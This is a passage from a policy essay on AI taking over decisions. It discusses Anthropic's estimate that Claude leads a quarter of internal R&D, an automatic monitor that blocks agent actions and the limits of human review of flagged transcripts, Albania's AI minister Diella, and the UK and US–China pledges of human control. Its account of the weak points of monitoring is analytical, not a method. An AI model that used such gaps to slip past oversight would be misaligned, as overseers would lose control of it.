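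In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give reasons to expect a slower change. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of government is open-ended, since questions such as how to divide a budget have no checkable answer. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

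Slow change would give people time to notice a loss of influence and pass laws against it, though they may react less to a slow loss than to a sudden one. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a gradual process that would be just as worrying if it took fifty years, so a slow pace doesn't refute it. The disagreement is mainly about whether competition will push organisations to give up human judgement before they have learned to manage without it.

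### AI research at Anthropic

Decisions will probably pass to AI first at AI companies, because their staff understand the tools and do most of their work on computers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The figure had been below 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

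The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks Anthropic collected from internal work records, messages and documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

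Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is a weakness, since models from one family are likely to share errors. Outside evidence points in the same direction but is incomplete. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR's best guess was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

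Even when AI leads a task, people at Anthropic still choose what to build and when to release it. The transfer has gone further in supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, and they attempted more than a billion actions over the month. An automatic monitor screened each action in advance and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. This low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed many actions it should have blocked.

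Another automatic system checks finished work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. If each review took half an hour, reading all the flagged transcripts would take 1,250 people working 40 hours a week. Human supervision of the agents therefore depends heavily on how well machines rank the cases, because even the best reviewers won't see an important transcript that is ranked too low.

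Anthropic also illustrates the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to slow frontier development together, but Anthropic continues to delegate more of the work to AI. It expects its figures to change if companies do slow down together.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama gave it responsibility for public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money, and promised that tenders would be completely free of corruption. Its seat in the cabinet gave it a higher formal position than any of Lem's advisers had.

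In practice, people still made the decisions. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. A year later the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was still announcing when procurement would begin to use AI. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice, gave a target of autumn the following year, while Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported in October 2026 that this would start that autumn.

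24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that in November 2026 Diella presented a new centralised purchasing system in a video message, and Rama announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni. Rama said at the presentation that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions, according to the government's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

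Diella did not end suspicion of corruption either. Another report in 24 ore, *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, cites the investigative network OCCRP as saying the agency that built Diella was under investigation for rigged tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation does not prove guilt, but it points to a problem that a machine minister cannot solve. Whoever builds and runs the system can influence the tenders, and the system's reputation for impartiality may make people less likely to look for corruption.

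Lem expected people to keep the title of controller while machines made the decisions, but Albania has given a machine the title and left the decisions to people. Its government was eager to use AI in procurement but had barely begun after a year, which supports Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. Anthropic's 26% shows that an organisation made up largely of software engineers can change much faster.

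### What the promises of human control would require

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails that he wants the G20 countries to adopt in a "Manchester Compact". Under them, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

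Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first of these. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the day before Burnham spoke, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Until such methods exist, a government that meant to honour this promise would have to keep AI out of tasks where one failure could do irreversible harm. To step in, it would also need staff who could still do the work after switching the system off.

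Prompt reporting would require a deadline and a definition of an incident. A law promised in the same statement would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but the statement contains no deadline for AI incidents. Independent checks would require access to the companies' evidence and a right to publish the findings, or at least to give them to a regulator. METR had access, but Anthropic could still redact what METR published.

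These guardrails mainly concern whether AI systems behave as intended. A ministry could satisfy all of them with an obedient, well-tested AI adviser and still follow its advice every time. To address the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, governments would also have to track how much of their revenue comes from people's work, how often officials reject AI advice, and whether they are right to do so.

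The American and Chinese promise is narrower. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

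The two governments would have to agree on what the words cover. Bessent used "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI, but Trump gave no specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A program that picks out tanks in satellite images might not count as superintelligence. "Major" actions could exclude a small drone strike, although many small strikes can add up to a war.

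The word "involved" is just as vague. Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate on military drones. Some weapons attack only on a human command, while others attack on their own unless a person stops them. Both involve a person, but the second kind attacks even if the officer overseeing it is slow or distracted. Even a rule requiring a human command would need to ensure that the officer has enough time to decide. If a system proposes 80 targets an hour to one officer, he has 45 seconds for each.

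Each country would also want evidence that the other was keeping the agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the press of a button whether an officer weighed the decision or approves everything.
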